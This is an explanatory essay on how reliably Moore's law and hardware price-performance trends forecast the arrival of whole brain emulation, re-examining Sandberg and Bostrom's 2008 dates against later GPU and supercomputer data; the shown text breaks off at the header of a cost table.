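# How reliable Moore's law is for forecasting when whole brain emulation becomes possible

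## What Moore's law says and what a brain emulation forecast takes from it

Whole brain emulation means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain does. Nobody has yet done it for a human brain. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, though people also use the name loosely for any steady exponential improvement in computing. To estimate when emulation might become possible, a forecaster can work out how much computing power the model would need, then extend the historical growth of computing power forward until it reaches that amount.

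Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describe brain emulation in the form most later work uses. Researchers would scan a brain's structure in detail and use the scan to build a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. An emulation has to reproduce the internal causes of a system's outputs, while a simulation only has to reproduce the outputs. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there is none.

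Researchers need three things to emulate a brain: a scan fine enough to show the connections between neurons, a model of how neurons work so that they can turn the images into something that runs, and a computer large and fast enough to run it. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work a little differently. They treat recording living brain activity as a separate task, because a wiring diagram does not show how often a neuron fires.

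The computer is the easiest of these requirements to forecast. Consumers and businesses buy better computers regardless of progress in neuroscience, and decades of sales have left a long record of speeds and prices. Brain scanning on the necessary scale has weak commercial backing and few researchers, and Sandberg and Bostrom rated it among the hardest parts to predict. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. A forecast based on Moore's law therefore gives a date for only one of the three requirements, and that one is chosen largely because it has a trend to extend.

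### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore's original observation was about manufacturing costs, and he made it while he was director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components (transistors, resistors, diodes and so on) a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. With too few, the cost of the silicon and its package is divided among only a few parts. With too many, defects are more likely and the manufacturer throws more chips away. The cheapest number, somewhere in between, was about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to be about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

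The number of components per chip at which each component cost least had roughly doubled every year. Moore extended this trend for ten years and predicted 65,000 components per chip in 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page, he drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964. He saw no reason for the rate to change for at least ten years, but called the longer term "a bit more uncertain".

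Moore's forecast was fairly accurate. In 1975 Intel, which Moore had since co-founded, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components. The lithography specialist Chris Mack points out in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* that this was only a factor of two below the forecast, which had extrapolated a thousandfold increase.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, then separated the growth into its causes to see whether it could continue. Since 1959, chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640, but the growth curve implied a factor of roughly 65,000. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the silicon. The newest memory chips wasted hardly any, so he estimated that cleverness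 could add at most another factor of four. Without further gains from it, he concluded, the number of components would double about every two years by the end of the decade.

Moore predicted the new rate correctly, but he expected growth to slow to it over five years. It slowed almost at once, as Mollick (2006) recounts in a history of the law. The new memory design, the charge-coupled device, proved sensitive to natural background radiation and failed. Someone who extended the yearly doubling from 1975 to 1985 would have expected a 1,024-fold increase, whereas doubling every two years gives a 32-fold increase. Moore avoided that error because he looked at the causes of the growth and knew what his own company was designing.

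### Four quantities under one name

Moore's own subject shifted between the two forecasts. In 1965 he counted components on the cheapest chips, and in 1975 on the most complex ones, a change that Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, describes as implicit. Others then moved the name much further. Tuomi finds it attached in the 1980s to a doubling of transistors every 18 months, at the beginning of the 1990s to a doubling of processor power, and later in that decade to a doubling of the computing power that a fixed sum buys. At least four different quantities now go by the name:

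- transistor density, the number of transistors on a given area of chip;
- cost per transistor;
- speed per chip, the number of operations that one chip carries out each second;
- speed per dollar, or price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys.

Density, cost and speed can change independently. On Moore's cost curve, a manufacturer who puts more components on a chip than the number that minimizes the cost of each gets a denser chip with more expensive components. Speed can also change without a change in transistor count. Mollick notes that Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and that a 1991 version with the same number of transistors ran 41 million. A faster machine can also cost more per unit of speed. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a small home-built cluster from 2007, which cost $48 for each billion operations per second, with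 a far more powerful commercial mainframe that cost over ten times as much for each billion.

An emulation forecast depends on how much computing speed a dollar buys in a given year. Forecasters usually state the speed a brain model needs in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where a floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point. Neurons all work at the same time, so programmers can divide the job among many processors. The density and speed of any single chip then matter little, because a project that needs more speed can buy more chips until it reaches the limit of its budget.

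Even price-performance is a simplified measure, because processors must also hold the model in memory and pass signals to one another. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that memory and communication now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains more than arithmetic does. But price-performance is the part of the problem with a long record, and most of the forecasting calculations use its trend.

### Why the four rose together

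For several decades the distinctions hardly mattered, because a smaller transistor was better in nearly every respect. Moore noted in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules for this shrinking, which engineers now call Dennard scaling.

The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) calculates the effect of shrinking every dimension of a transistor, and lowering its voltage, by a factor of 1.4.

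- Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip.
- Each one switches 1.4 times as fast.
- Each switch uses about 2.7 times less energy. That energy depends on the capacitance of the circuit, which falls by 1.4, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by 1.4 × 1.4.

Twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, carry out about 2.7 times as many switches per second. Since each switch uses 2.7 times less energy, the heat from every square millimetre stays the same. That last result is what let the process repeat. Without it, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) explains, adding transistors would in the end have melted the chip. (Practice was looser than theory. Supply voltages stuck at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and chips did get hotter.)

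The calculation also helps explain why people quote two different doubling times. If a shrink comes every two years, the number of transistors doubles in 24 months, but the number of switches per second doubles in about 16 or 17 months. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives a figure close to this, 18 months, as the usual doubling time for computing speed.

The cost per transistor fell as density rose because manufacturers held the price of finished silicon nearly steady, at around a billion dollars an acre by Moore's estimate. At a constant price per area, doubling the density halves the cost per transistor. According to Mack, manufacturers kept the price steady by raising the share of usable chips from about 20 percent in the 1970s to between 80 and 90 percent, using larger wafers, and printing circuits with machines that became 100 times more expensive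 but also 100 times faster. Over 50 years, the cost per transistor fell from about $30 to roughly a billionth of a dollar, or about 35 halvings.

In the 1990s, forecasters could estimate growth in computing speed per dollar fairly accurately from growth in transistor counts. This method became unreliable in the early 2000s, when engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage and Dennard scaling broke down.

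### Doubling time and decade time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. Emulation forecasts deal with very large factors, so they more often count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and use the decade time, which is the number of years a quantity takes to grow tenfold. ("Decade" here means a factor of ten, not ten years.) Ten is about 2^3.32, so the decade time is about 3.32 times the doubling time.

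If a project's budget buys 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s today and price-performance doubles every two years, the decade time, in which price-performance grows tenfold, is 6.6 years. The same money buys 32 times as much after ten years and 1,024 times as much, or just over 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, after twenty. If the brain model needs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, the project is three orders of magnitude short today and has to wait about twenty years. Two years before then, it can still afford only half of what it needs. Exponential growth can therefore turn a very large shortfall into a fairly near date, but that date depends heavily on the growth continuing without interruption.

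### A regularity that people keep up

No law of physics requires transistor density to double on schedule. Dennard's rules describe what engineers gain from shrinking transistors, but not when the next shrink will arrive. That depends on research budgets, factories and customers, and for much of the history of Moore's law it also depended on the law itself. According to Mollick, firms used the predicted density as a production target and planned their research and equipment around it. By roughly hitting the target, they made the prediction look more reliable to the next round of planners. Mack, who spent his career in the industry, adds that firms had a motive to keep up the pace because they risked falling behind competitors if they let it slip.

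Tuomi rejects this account. He argues that the law never described the industry accurately, and survived because people could choose the version and the data that suited them. He is partly right. Mollick, who is friendlier to the law, calls it a number of different laws that replaced one another, and shows that Moore's 1975 chart left out the chips of 1965 to 1968, which would have fallen below the line. But the objection is stronger against any single famous figure, such as a doubling every 18 months, than against the existence of a steady trend. Mollick fitted a curve to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months. Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future* finds practically the same rate in a different source, with a doubling every 2.2 years in manufacturing data from 1994 to 2002. Density grew exponentially for a long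 time, though somewhat more slowly than in the popular versions of the law.

Tuomi attributes the trend to unusual economic conditions, in which customers were ready to buy whatever the industry could make. The disagreement has limited importance for a forecaster because, whether planning or demand kept the trend going, it depends on arrangements among people, which can change. Planning is also better at sustaining the trend in the near future than in the distant future. The industry's shared 2001 roadmap extended only to 2016.

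Emulation forecasts often extend much further ahead than any such plan, and further than the ten years Moore was willing to vouch for. Over such long periods, small differences in the assumed rate lead to large differences in predicted computing power. People have used "Moore's law" to mean a doubling every 18 months and a doubling every 24. The two predictions differ by a factor of about 3 after 10 years, 32 after 30 years, and 1,000 after 60. Both also depend on the trend continuing, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought less likely the further ahead one looks.

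## Calculating an emulation date from a computing trend

To turn a computing trend into a date, a forecaster needs a starting year and four numbers:

- C, the computing speed the emulation needs, in FLOP/s;
- B, the hardware budget, in dollars;
- M, price-performance in the starting year, in FLOP/s per dollar;
- D, the decade time of price-performance, in years.

In the starting year the budget buys a speed of B × M. Price-performance grows tenfold every D years, so after t years the same budget buys B × M × 10<sup>t/D</sup>. The emulation becomes affordable when this amount reaches C. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives the basic formula:

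date = start year + D × log<sub>10</sub>(C / (B × M))

The logarithm, or gap, is the number of orders of magnitude between the speed the budget buys at the start and the speed the emulation needs. The wait is the gap multiplied by the decade time. The project in the earlier example was three orders of magnitude short, so its gap is 3.

On a chart, the emulation date is where the rising line of affordable computing speed crosses the flat line of required speed. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, credits the philosopher Toby Ord with suggesting this way of finding the earliest possible date. The calculation normally assumes one emulation running as fast as a living brain. A slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power, so one running at a tenth of that speed needs only a tenth of C.

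### How errors in the inputs move the date

Any error in the assumed time for a tenfold increase in computing grows in proportion to the number of tenfold increases still needed. Suppose a forecaster assumes that each one takes four years, but it really takes five. If emulation requires three tenfold increases, the forecast date is three years too early. If it requires ten, the date is ten years too early.

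If C, B or M is wrong by a factor of ten, the gap is wrong by 1 and the date moves by one decade time. If the decade time is four years, the date moves by four years, whether the target is ten years away or a hundred. An error of a factor of two moves the date by one doubling time. The three inputs also trade off, so multiplying the budget by ten has the same effect as finding a brain model that needs a tenth of the computing.

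Bostrom (1998) made an early calculation of this kind in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, though he was asking about human-level artificial intelligence rather than the emulation of a particular brain. He started from the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997, 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, which takes the place of B × M. He estimated the brain's processing power at 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, leaving the supercomputer short by 1.8 to 4.8 orders of magnitude.

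Bostrom considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months, which correspond to decade times of 3.3 and 5.0 years. He concluded that supercomputers would reach the low estimate in 2004 or 2008 and the high one in 2015 or 2024. The formula gives 2004 or 2007 and 2014 or 2022, so he seems to have rounded up slightly. The longer doubling time delayed the date by four years for the smaller gap and nine for the larger. He also wrote that raising the high estimate tenfold would add only "three to five years", which is one decade time at each rate.

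The low estimate held up well. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second by October 2005. In a 2000 postscript, Bostrom argued for forecasting price-performance instead of processor speed, because supercomputers were gaining speed by adding processors.

### Two price trends from 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom made this calculation for brain emulation in their 2008 report, often called the Roadmap after its subtitle. Their calculation remains the standard example. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still presents the report as the technical roadmap for emulation, although it wrongly credits it with a 50 percent probability of emulation by 2064, a figure that comes from Sandberg's 2014 simulation. Each date in the 2008 table is the earliest year in which a given budget would buy the necessary speed if the trend continued, with no probability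 attached.

Sandberg and Bostrom used two trends, a cautious one for commodity computers (ordinary machines that anyone can buy) and an optimistic one for supercomputers.

For commodity computers they had a long record of prices and of speeds in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years. An emulation depends on floating-point speed, however, and in their data this had grown a little more slowly. When MIPS rose tenfold, FLOP/s rose by a factor of about 10<sup>0.88</sup>, or 7.6. Their formula for year t is

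millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 × 10<sup>0.88(t − 2007)/5.6</sup>

Dividing 5.6 by 0.88 gives a decade time of about 6.4 years for FLOP/s per dollar. In the basic formula, D is this decade time and M is the 2007 value of 2.33 million FLOP/s per dollar.

For supercomputers, Sandberg and Bostrom took the growth rate from the Top500 list, a ranking of the world's 500 most powerful machines. Speeds on the list had grown tenfold every 3.7 years between 1993 and 2008. The list contains no prices, so they set the starting level from a single computer, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which ran 1.026 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and cost about $100 million. This gives

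millions of FLOP/s per dollar = 10.26 × 10<sup>(t − 2008)/3.7</sup>

The slope of the supercomputer formula is a weakness because the formula treats all the growth in the speed of the largest machines, as recorded in the Top500 data, as a fall in the price of computing. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves thought a likely reason for the fast growth was that each machine contained more and more processors. If the machines also became more expensive as they grew, price-performance was improving more slowly than the formula implies.

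### The dates and how they diverge

Sandberg and Bostrom did not know how detailed a model of the brain must be, so they calculated a date for each of several levels of detail. They estimated C at each level by multiplying the number of parts in the model by the operations per part and the time steps per second. Three of the levels cover most of the range. A spiking neural network represents neurons, their connections and their firing. An electrophysiological model adds the voltages and ion currents inside small compartments of each neuron. The most detailed model tracks single molecules.

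| Level of detail | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Commodity computers | Supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2068 | 2033 |
| Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2201 | 2111 |

The first commodity date is easy to check. In 2007 a budget of $1 million bought 2.33 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s. The gap to 10<sup>18</sup> is 5.63, and 5.63 times 6.36 years is 35.8 years, which leads to late 2042. (The table drops the fractions of a year.)

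The dates in the two columns differ by 23 years in the first row, 35 in the second and 90 in the third. Each extra order of magnitude takes 6.4 years on the commodity trend and 3.7 on the supercomputer trend, so it widens the gap by about 2.7 years. No one in 2008 could have used current prices to tell which trend was right, because the two formulas differ by only a factor of three in price-performance for that year. Nearly all of the 90-year gap comes from the difference between their slopes.

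Even the commodity trend alone leaves a wide range. Sandberg and Bostrom give a 95 percent interval of 3.5 to 8.7 years for the decade time of MIPS per dollar, but their table uses only the middle value, 5.6. Running the two ends of the interval through their formula gives:

- 2029 to 2062 for a spiking network;
- 2045 to 2102 for an electrophysiological model;
- 2128 to 2309 for single molecules.

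The range widens from 33 years to 57 and then to 181. Its ends match the fastest and slowest growth found in separate fits to 20-year stretches of the record. Fitting one curve to the whole record gave a much narrower interval, 5.3 to 5.9 years, and would put the spiking network between 2040 and 2044. The narrow interval is right only if a single steady rate underlies the whole record, and the separate fits are evidence against that.

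An error in C has a smaller effect if it is small. Sandberg and Bostrom reasoned that exact numbers were unnecessary because an extra order of magnitude of complexity "only adds circa 5 years". This is a fair defence of the estimate for any one level of detail, but it is less reassuring about the choice between levels. Moving from spiking neurons to electrophysiology adds four orders of magnitude, which delays the date by about 15 years on the supercomputer trend or 25 on the commodity trend.

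The same reasoning gives dates for animal emulations. A mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses (the connections between neurons) as a human brain. If the computing load is proportional to the number of synapses, the gap for a mouse is three orders of magnitude smaller, and its emulation becomes affordable 19 years before a human one on the commodity trend and 11 years before on the supercomputer trend. For a macaque, with 14 percent of the human number, the lead is 5.4 or 3.2 years. A slower trend therefore means a longer warning period between the first mammal emulations and the first human one, at least if computing power is the last obstacle.

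Sandberg and Bostrom also calculated when $1 million would buy enough memory, which had a decade time of 4.8 years. They arrived at 2019 for both spiking and electrophysiological models and 2069 for single molecules. Enough memory never arrives later than enough processing speed in these cases, so speed determines the date. However, these figures cover only storage capacity. In the same data, memory access time had improved tenfold only every 18.9 years, and the basic formula has no term for it. That omission is serious if Zanichelli and colleagues are right about how much memory and communication now matter.

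### The wrong budget in the supercomputer column

Sandberg and Bostrom label both columns of dates "$1 million". For commodity computers this is correct, but their own supercomputer formula does not give the printed dates for that sum. In 2008, $1 million bought 1.026 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s on the formula. The gap to 10<sup>18</sup> is 4.99, and at 3.7 years per order of magnitude the wait is 18.5 years, which leads to 2026 and not to 2019. Repeating the calculation for $100 million reproduces the printed dates:

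| Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Printed date | Recalculated for $100 million | Recalculated for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 | 2019.1 | 2026.5 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 | 2033.9 | 2041.3 |
| 10<sup>43</sup> | 2111 | 2111.6 | 2119.0 |

Another row of the original table supports the same explanation. For a model that needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, Sandberg and Bostrom give the date 2008 and cite Roadrunner in a footnote as the machine that had just reached this speed. Roadrunner cost about $100 million. Most likely, they calculated the column's dates for a machine at that price and then gave the column the heading of the one beside it.

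The mistake also affects their adjustment for a "Manhattan project" that spends $1 billion. They subtract three decade times from every date, since $1 billion is a thousand times $1 million. For supercomputers, that is 11.1 years. Subtracting it from 2019 implies that $1 billion would already have bought 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s in 2008, but at Roadrunner's price it would have bought about 10<sup>16</sup>, a hundredth of that. Subtracting 11.1 years from the recalculated date of 2026 gives 2015.

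The wrong label puts B off by two orders of magnitude, which shifts every date by twice the time a tenfold improvement takes, or 7.4 years. That is about a third of the 23-year disagreement between the columns for a spiking network, but less than a tenth of the 90-year disagreement for single molecules, where the difference in slope accumulates over far more orders of magnitude. A forecaster should therefore check the budget and starting price carefully for a nearby target, but the growth rate matters much more for a distant one.

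An error in the starting price, M, also shifts all the dates equally. Sandberg and Bostrom put this uncertainty at one order of magnitude or more for supercomputers, or at least 3.7 years, since machines on sale at the same time differed that much in value for money. They also mention a debate over whether consumer graphics chips already delivered a billion FLOP/s for about $0.20, which could make the uncertainty larger. That price would be nearly 500 times better than Roadrunner's, and if emulation software could run well on such chips, every supercomputer date would move about ten years earlier.

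Grace (2015), in an analysis for the forecasting project AI Impacts, repeated the dates with their $1 million label and compared them with her own calculation, which used the hourly cost of computing instead of a purchase price. She estimated that 10<sup>18</sup>, 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s would cost about $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour at 2015 prices. The last speed is for a model that also includes the chemistry of the cell's metabolism. To compete with a person paid $100 an hour, these costs would have to fall by 3, 7 and 10 orders of magnitude. At about four years per order of magnitude, this would take 12, 28 and 40 years, until 2027, 2043 and 2055.

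Grace judged her dates broadly in line with the 2008 ones, and they agree better than the printed table suggests. A computer that costs $100 an hour and runs continuously for three years costs about $2.6 million in total, so her budget is close to $1 million and far from $100 million. The printed supercomputer dates for her three speeds are 2019, 2033 and 2044, which are 8 to 11 years earlier than hers. The dates recalculated for $1 million are 2026, 2041 and 2052, only one to three years earlier than hers. The dates agree partly because the two forecasts assume similar rates of improvement, with a tenfold gain taking four years in one and 3.7 years in the other.

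### Emulation before mid-century

Sandberg and Bostrom drew what they called a rough conclusion from their table. If electrophysiological models are detailed enough, it should be possible to emulate a full human brain before the middle of the century, and simple mammals one to two decades earlier.

The mistaken label does not overturn this conclusion, but the conclusion depends on either the faster supercomputer trend or a very large budget. On the supercomputer trend, 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s becomes affordable for $1 million in 2041. On the commodity trend, the same sum is not enough until 2068, and only a $1 billion project would reach that speed before 2050, in 2049.

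Solving the formula for D gives the longest decade time that would still close the gap by a given date. Starting from the supercomputer price of 2008, a $1 million project has to close a gap of 9.0 in the 42 years to 2050, which requires a decade time of at most 4.7 years. A $1 billion project has a gap of 6.0, which allows a decade time of up to 7.0 years. Growth since 2008 has not matched the supercomputer trend. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* puts the decade time for graphics chips at 8.2 years, while the figures in Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* imply about 5.6 years for AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025.

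Sandberg and Bostrom's dates assume that Moore's law "continues unchanged", though they also write that such laws "will presumably break at some point". The 2007 edition of the semiconductor industry's own roadmap made fairly confident projections only as far as 2016 and listed the research problems to solve on the way to 2022. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that 2022 was close compared with the time emulation was likely to take, and add that faster chips might not translate directly into faster supercomputers. Only one of the six dates in the first table above falls before 2022, the supercomputer date for a spiking network, and correcting the budget to $1 million moves it to 2026.

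They extended the trends anyway because computing had kept growing exponentially as it moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and because firms with large investments at stake would pay to keep it growing. This is a good reason to expect computers to keep improving, but a weaker reason to expect the same rate of improvement, since the decade time had varied between 3.5 and 8.7 years during those changes. Bostrom had made a similar distinction ten years earlier. He doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years. He thought processor speed might well go on doubling after that, but a forecaster would need another argument to show that it would, such as a study of what is physically feasible.

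## Choosing which trend to extrapolate, and how the 2008 choices turned out

The growth rate matters most for a distant target, but the history of computing does not yield a single rate. A forecaster has to choose which machines and years to include, what numerical precision to count (the number of bits a chip uses for each number), and which prices to divide performance by. Each choice changes the estimated rate, so two forecasters can both fit their data correctly and still predict dates decades apart.

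### One record, several slopes

The price data in the 2008 Roadmap contain several trends. Sandberg and Bostrom first plotted the speed of each computer in MIPS and found a tenfold gain every 7.1 years. Dividing speed by price shortened the time for a tenfold gain to 5.6 years, since computers had also become cheaper. When they compared only computers of similar price, that time ranged from 4.3 to 7.1 years, and the cheapest machines improved fastest.

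The choice of benchmark matters about as much. On Linpack, which tests floating-point speed by having a computer solve a large system of linear equations, speed per dollar grew tenfold every 7.7 years. Fewer computers had Linpack scores, so Sandberg and Bostrom used the 6.4-year figure they had converted from MIPS. Using 7.7 years would have moved their commodity date for a spiking network from 2042 to 2050.

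The choice of years matters even more. The narrow interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years around Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 5.6 came from bootstrapping, which means refitting the curve to many new datasets drawn at random from the original, each of which can include the same computer more than once. The spread of the fitted slopes indicates how much the result depends on which computers happened to be in the sample. But Sandberg and Bostrom's separate fits to 20-year stretches gave decade times of roughly 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, all outside the interval.

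The two results are compatible because every resampled dataset still contains computers from all the decades. Every refitted line therefore averages the fast periods with the slow one, and these averages are nearly the same. Adding more computers from the same years would narrow the interval but reveal nothing about the next twenty years. A forecaster needs to know how much the rate varies from one period to another, and the record provides only two or three periods to compare.

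The slow stretch was in the 1970s and 1980s, perhaps because makers of cheap home computers saved money by using weaker processors. Someone extrapolating that trend from 1990 would have expected computing per dollar to improve 14-fold in ten years. The rate in the latest window corresponds to an improvement of about 720-fold over the same length of time.

### Graphics chips from 2006 to 2021

Large computing projects now run mostly on graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out many calculations at once. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, fitted trends to 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021. It counted 32-bit operations and found three different rates:

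- for all 470 GPUs, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, a decade time of 8.2 years;
- for 26 GPUs that researchers had used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, a decade time of 6.9;
- for the GPUs that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, it doubled every 2.95 years, a decade time of 9.8.

Epoch AI attributes part of the faster trend for machine learning GPUs to buying habits. The older GPUs in that group were middling value for money and the latest were among the best, so the group improved faster than GPUs in general. This extra improvement ends once all buyers are choosing the best-value GPUs.

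A similar limit applies to the full set of GPUs. Over those fifteen years, the gap between the typical GPU and the best one narrowed by about a factor of two. It cannot keep narrowing at that rate for many more decades, because the typical GPU would eventually overtake the best. Epoch AI reasonably recommends a doubling time of about 2.5 years to describe the period, but the slower trend of the best GPUs is the safer guide for extrapolating thirty or forty years.

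### Fewer bits per number

A chip runs faster when each number has fewer bits, because the circuits are smaller and there is less data to move. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (Epoch AI, 2023) found that AI chips were on average about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers, and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit numbers, as with 32-bit numbers. Shorter numbers account for only part of the speedup, because chips reach these speeds using special units that chip makers added for multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers).

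Lowering precision raises price-performance once, but it can look like faster growth. Suppose the underlying decade time is 8.2 years, and over a ten-year period chips also gain a factor of 8 by moving from 32 bits to 16. A single line fitted to the whole period has a decade time of 4.7 years, so a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 19 years to close. A more careful forecaster subtracts the one-off gain of 0.9 orders of magnitude from the gap, applies 8.2 years to each of the remaining 3.1, and gets 25 years. The gain is also hard to repeat many times, because going from 64 bits to 4 takes four halvings and leaves only two more.

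Epoch AI's data from 2022 fit this account. Among the 91 GPUs with 16-bit figures, price-performance doubled every 2.3 years, close to the 32-bit rate, though with a wide interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years. Bergal had estimated in 2019 that price-performance took 14.7 years to improve tenfold at 32 bits and only 6.1 years for the fastest kind of 16-bit operation. Epoch AI gives that estimate little weight because it used just nine data points.

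### What buyers actually pay

For its 2026 estimate, Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers had spent on them, so the most popular chips count most. A trend based on list prices counts a chip that hardly anyone bought as heavily as one that sold widely.

Epoch AI also adjusts for precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which gives bit-operations per second. If a chip doubles its speed by halving the bits, its score stays the same.

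On this measure, the average dollar bought 49 percent more performance each year (90 percent interval: 36 to 66 percent). At that rate, performance per dollar doubles in 1.7 years and grows tenfold in about 5.7 years, with a range of 4.5 to 7.5 years. Two earlier estimates from the same institute were slower. In 2022 it called a doubling time below two years implausible for GPUs, and *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman 2024) reported growth equivalent to a tenfold increase in 8.8 years.

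The 49 percent averages two very different periods. Until mid-2024, price-performance grew by only 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. The decade time would be about 40 years if the first trend continued and 3.3 years if the second did. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40 percent a year, partly because nearly a third of the spending in early 2023 went to better-value chips outside the main Nvidia lines. Three years of data cover too few chip generations to establish a long-term rate.

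Adjusting for bits also doesn't remove the gain from matrix units. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second on its matrix units and about 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second on its ordinary ones. When each figure is multiplied by the number of bits per operation, the first is still more than seven times the second.

Weighting by spending lets some events that have little to do with engineering affect the average. In the second quarter of 2024, about a tenth of the money went to the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with US export rules. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, which pulled the average down. Epoch AI also counts Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, which pushes the average up because an outside buyer would probably have to pay more.

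Forecasters also define price differently. The 2026 estimate covers the chip alone, but in another comparison Epoch AI includes a share of the server around it and adjusts for inflation with an industry price index. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* adjusts with consumer prices, because these reflect what else the money could have bought. This also makes sense for an emulation project with a fixed budget. Inflation has a fairly small effect over three years. Without any adjustment, the 49 percent becomes 45 percent and the decade time rises by about five months.

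The next table applies five of these trends to the same gap of four orders of magnitude, starting in 2026.

| Trend | Years covered | Decade time (years) | Time to close the gap (years) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of Top500 supercomputers | 1993–2008 | 3.7 | 15 | 2041 |
| AI chips, by spending and adjusted for bits | 2023–2025 | 5.7 | 23 | 2049 |
| GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 6.9 | 27 | 2053 |
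| All GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 8.2 | 33 | 2059 |
| Best GPU of each month, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 9.8 | 39 | 2065 |

### Scoring the 2008 formulas

Enough time has passed to compare Sandberg and Bostrom's two price formulas with real hardware. For the start of 2026 they give, in FLOP/s per dollar:

- commodity computers: 2.33 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>0.88 × 19/5.6</sup> = 2.3 × 10<sup>9</sup>
- supercomputers: 10.26 × 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>18/3.7</sup> = 7.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>

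These forecasts are in 2007 and 2008 dollars. US consumer prices have risen by about half since then, so in 2025 dollars the forecasts become 1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> and 5.0 × 10<sup>11</sup>. They now differ by a factor of more than 300, so they are easy to tell apart.

El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is a good test because its price is public. The Department of Energy's *DOE’s NNSA signs $600 million contract to build its first exascale supercomputer* (2019) put the contract at $600 million, and Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) gave the same figure when the machine was dedicated. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists its Linpack score as 1.809 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. The Chinese machine LineShine has since overtaken it with 2.198 × 10<sup>18</sup>, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains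 top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026), but El Capitan's score had not changed by November 2026. Dividing El Capitan's speed by its price gives 3.0 × 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP/s per dollar.

For single chips, the result depends on precision. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $26,000 in 2025, and its performance ratios imply about $42,000 for the GB300, the Blackwell chip that buyers spent the most on in late 2025. The average AI chip sold at that time delivered 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bit-operations per second per dollar. Dividing by 16 gives about 9 × 10<sup>10</sup> 16-bit operations per second per dollar. The best consumer graphics card in Epoch AI's 2023 data, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, delivered 4.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per dollar over an assumed life of two years, or 6.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s per dollar.

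The last column of the table below shows what 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would cost, the speed Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for a spiking neural network.

| Forecast or hardware | Precision | FLOP/s per dollar | Cost of 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s |
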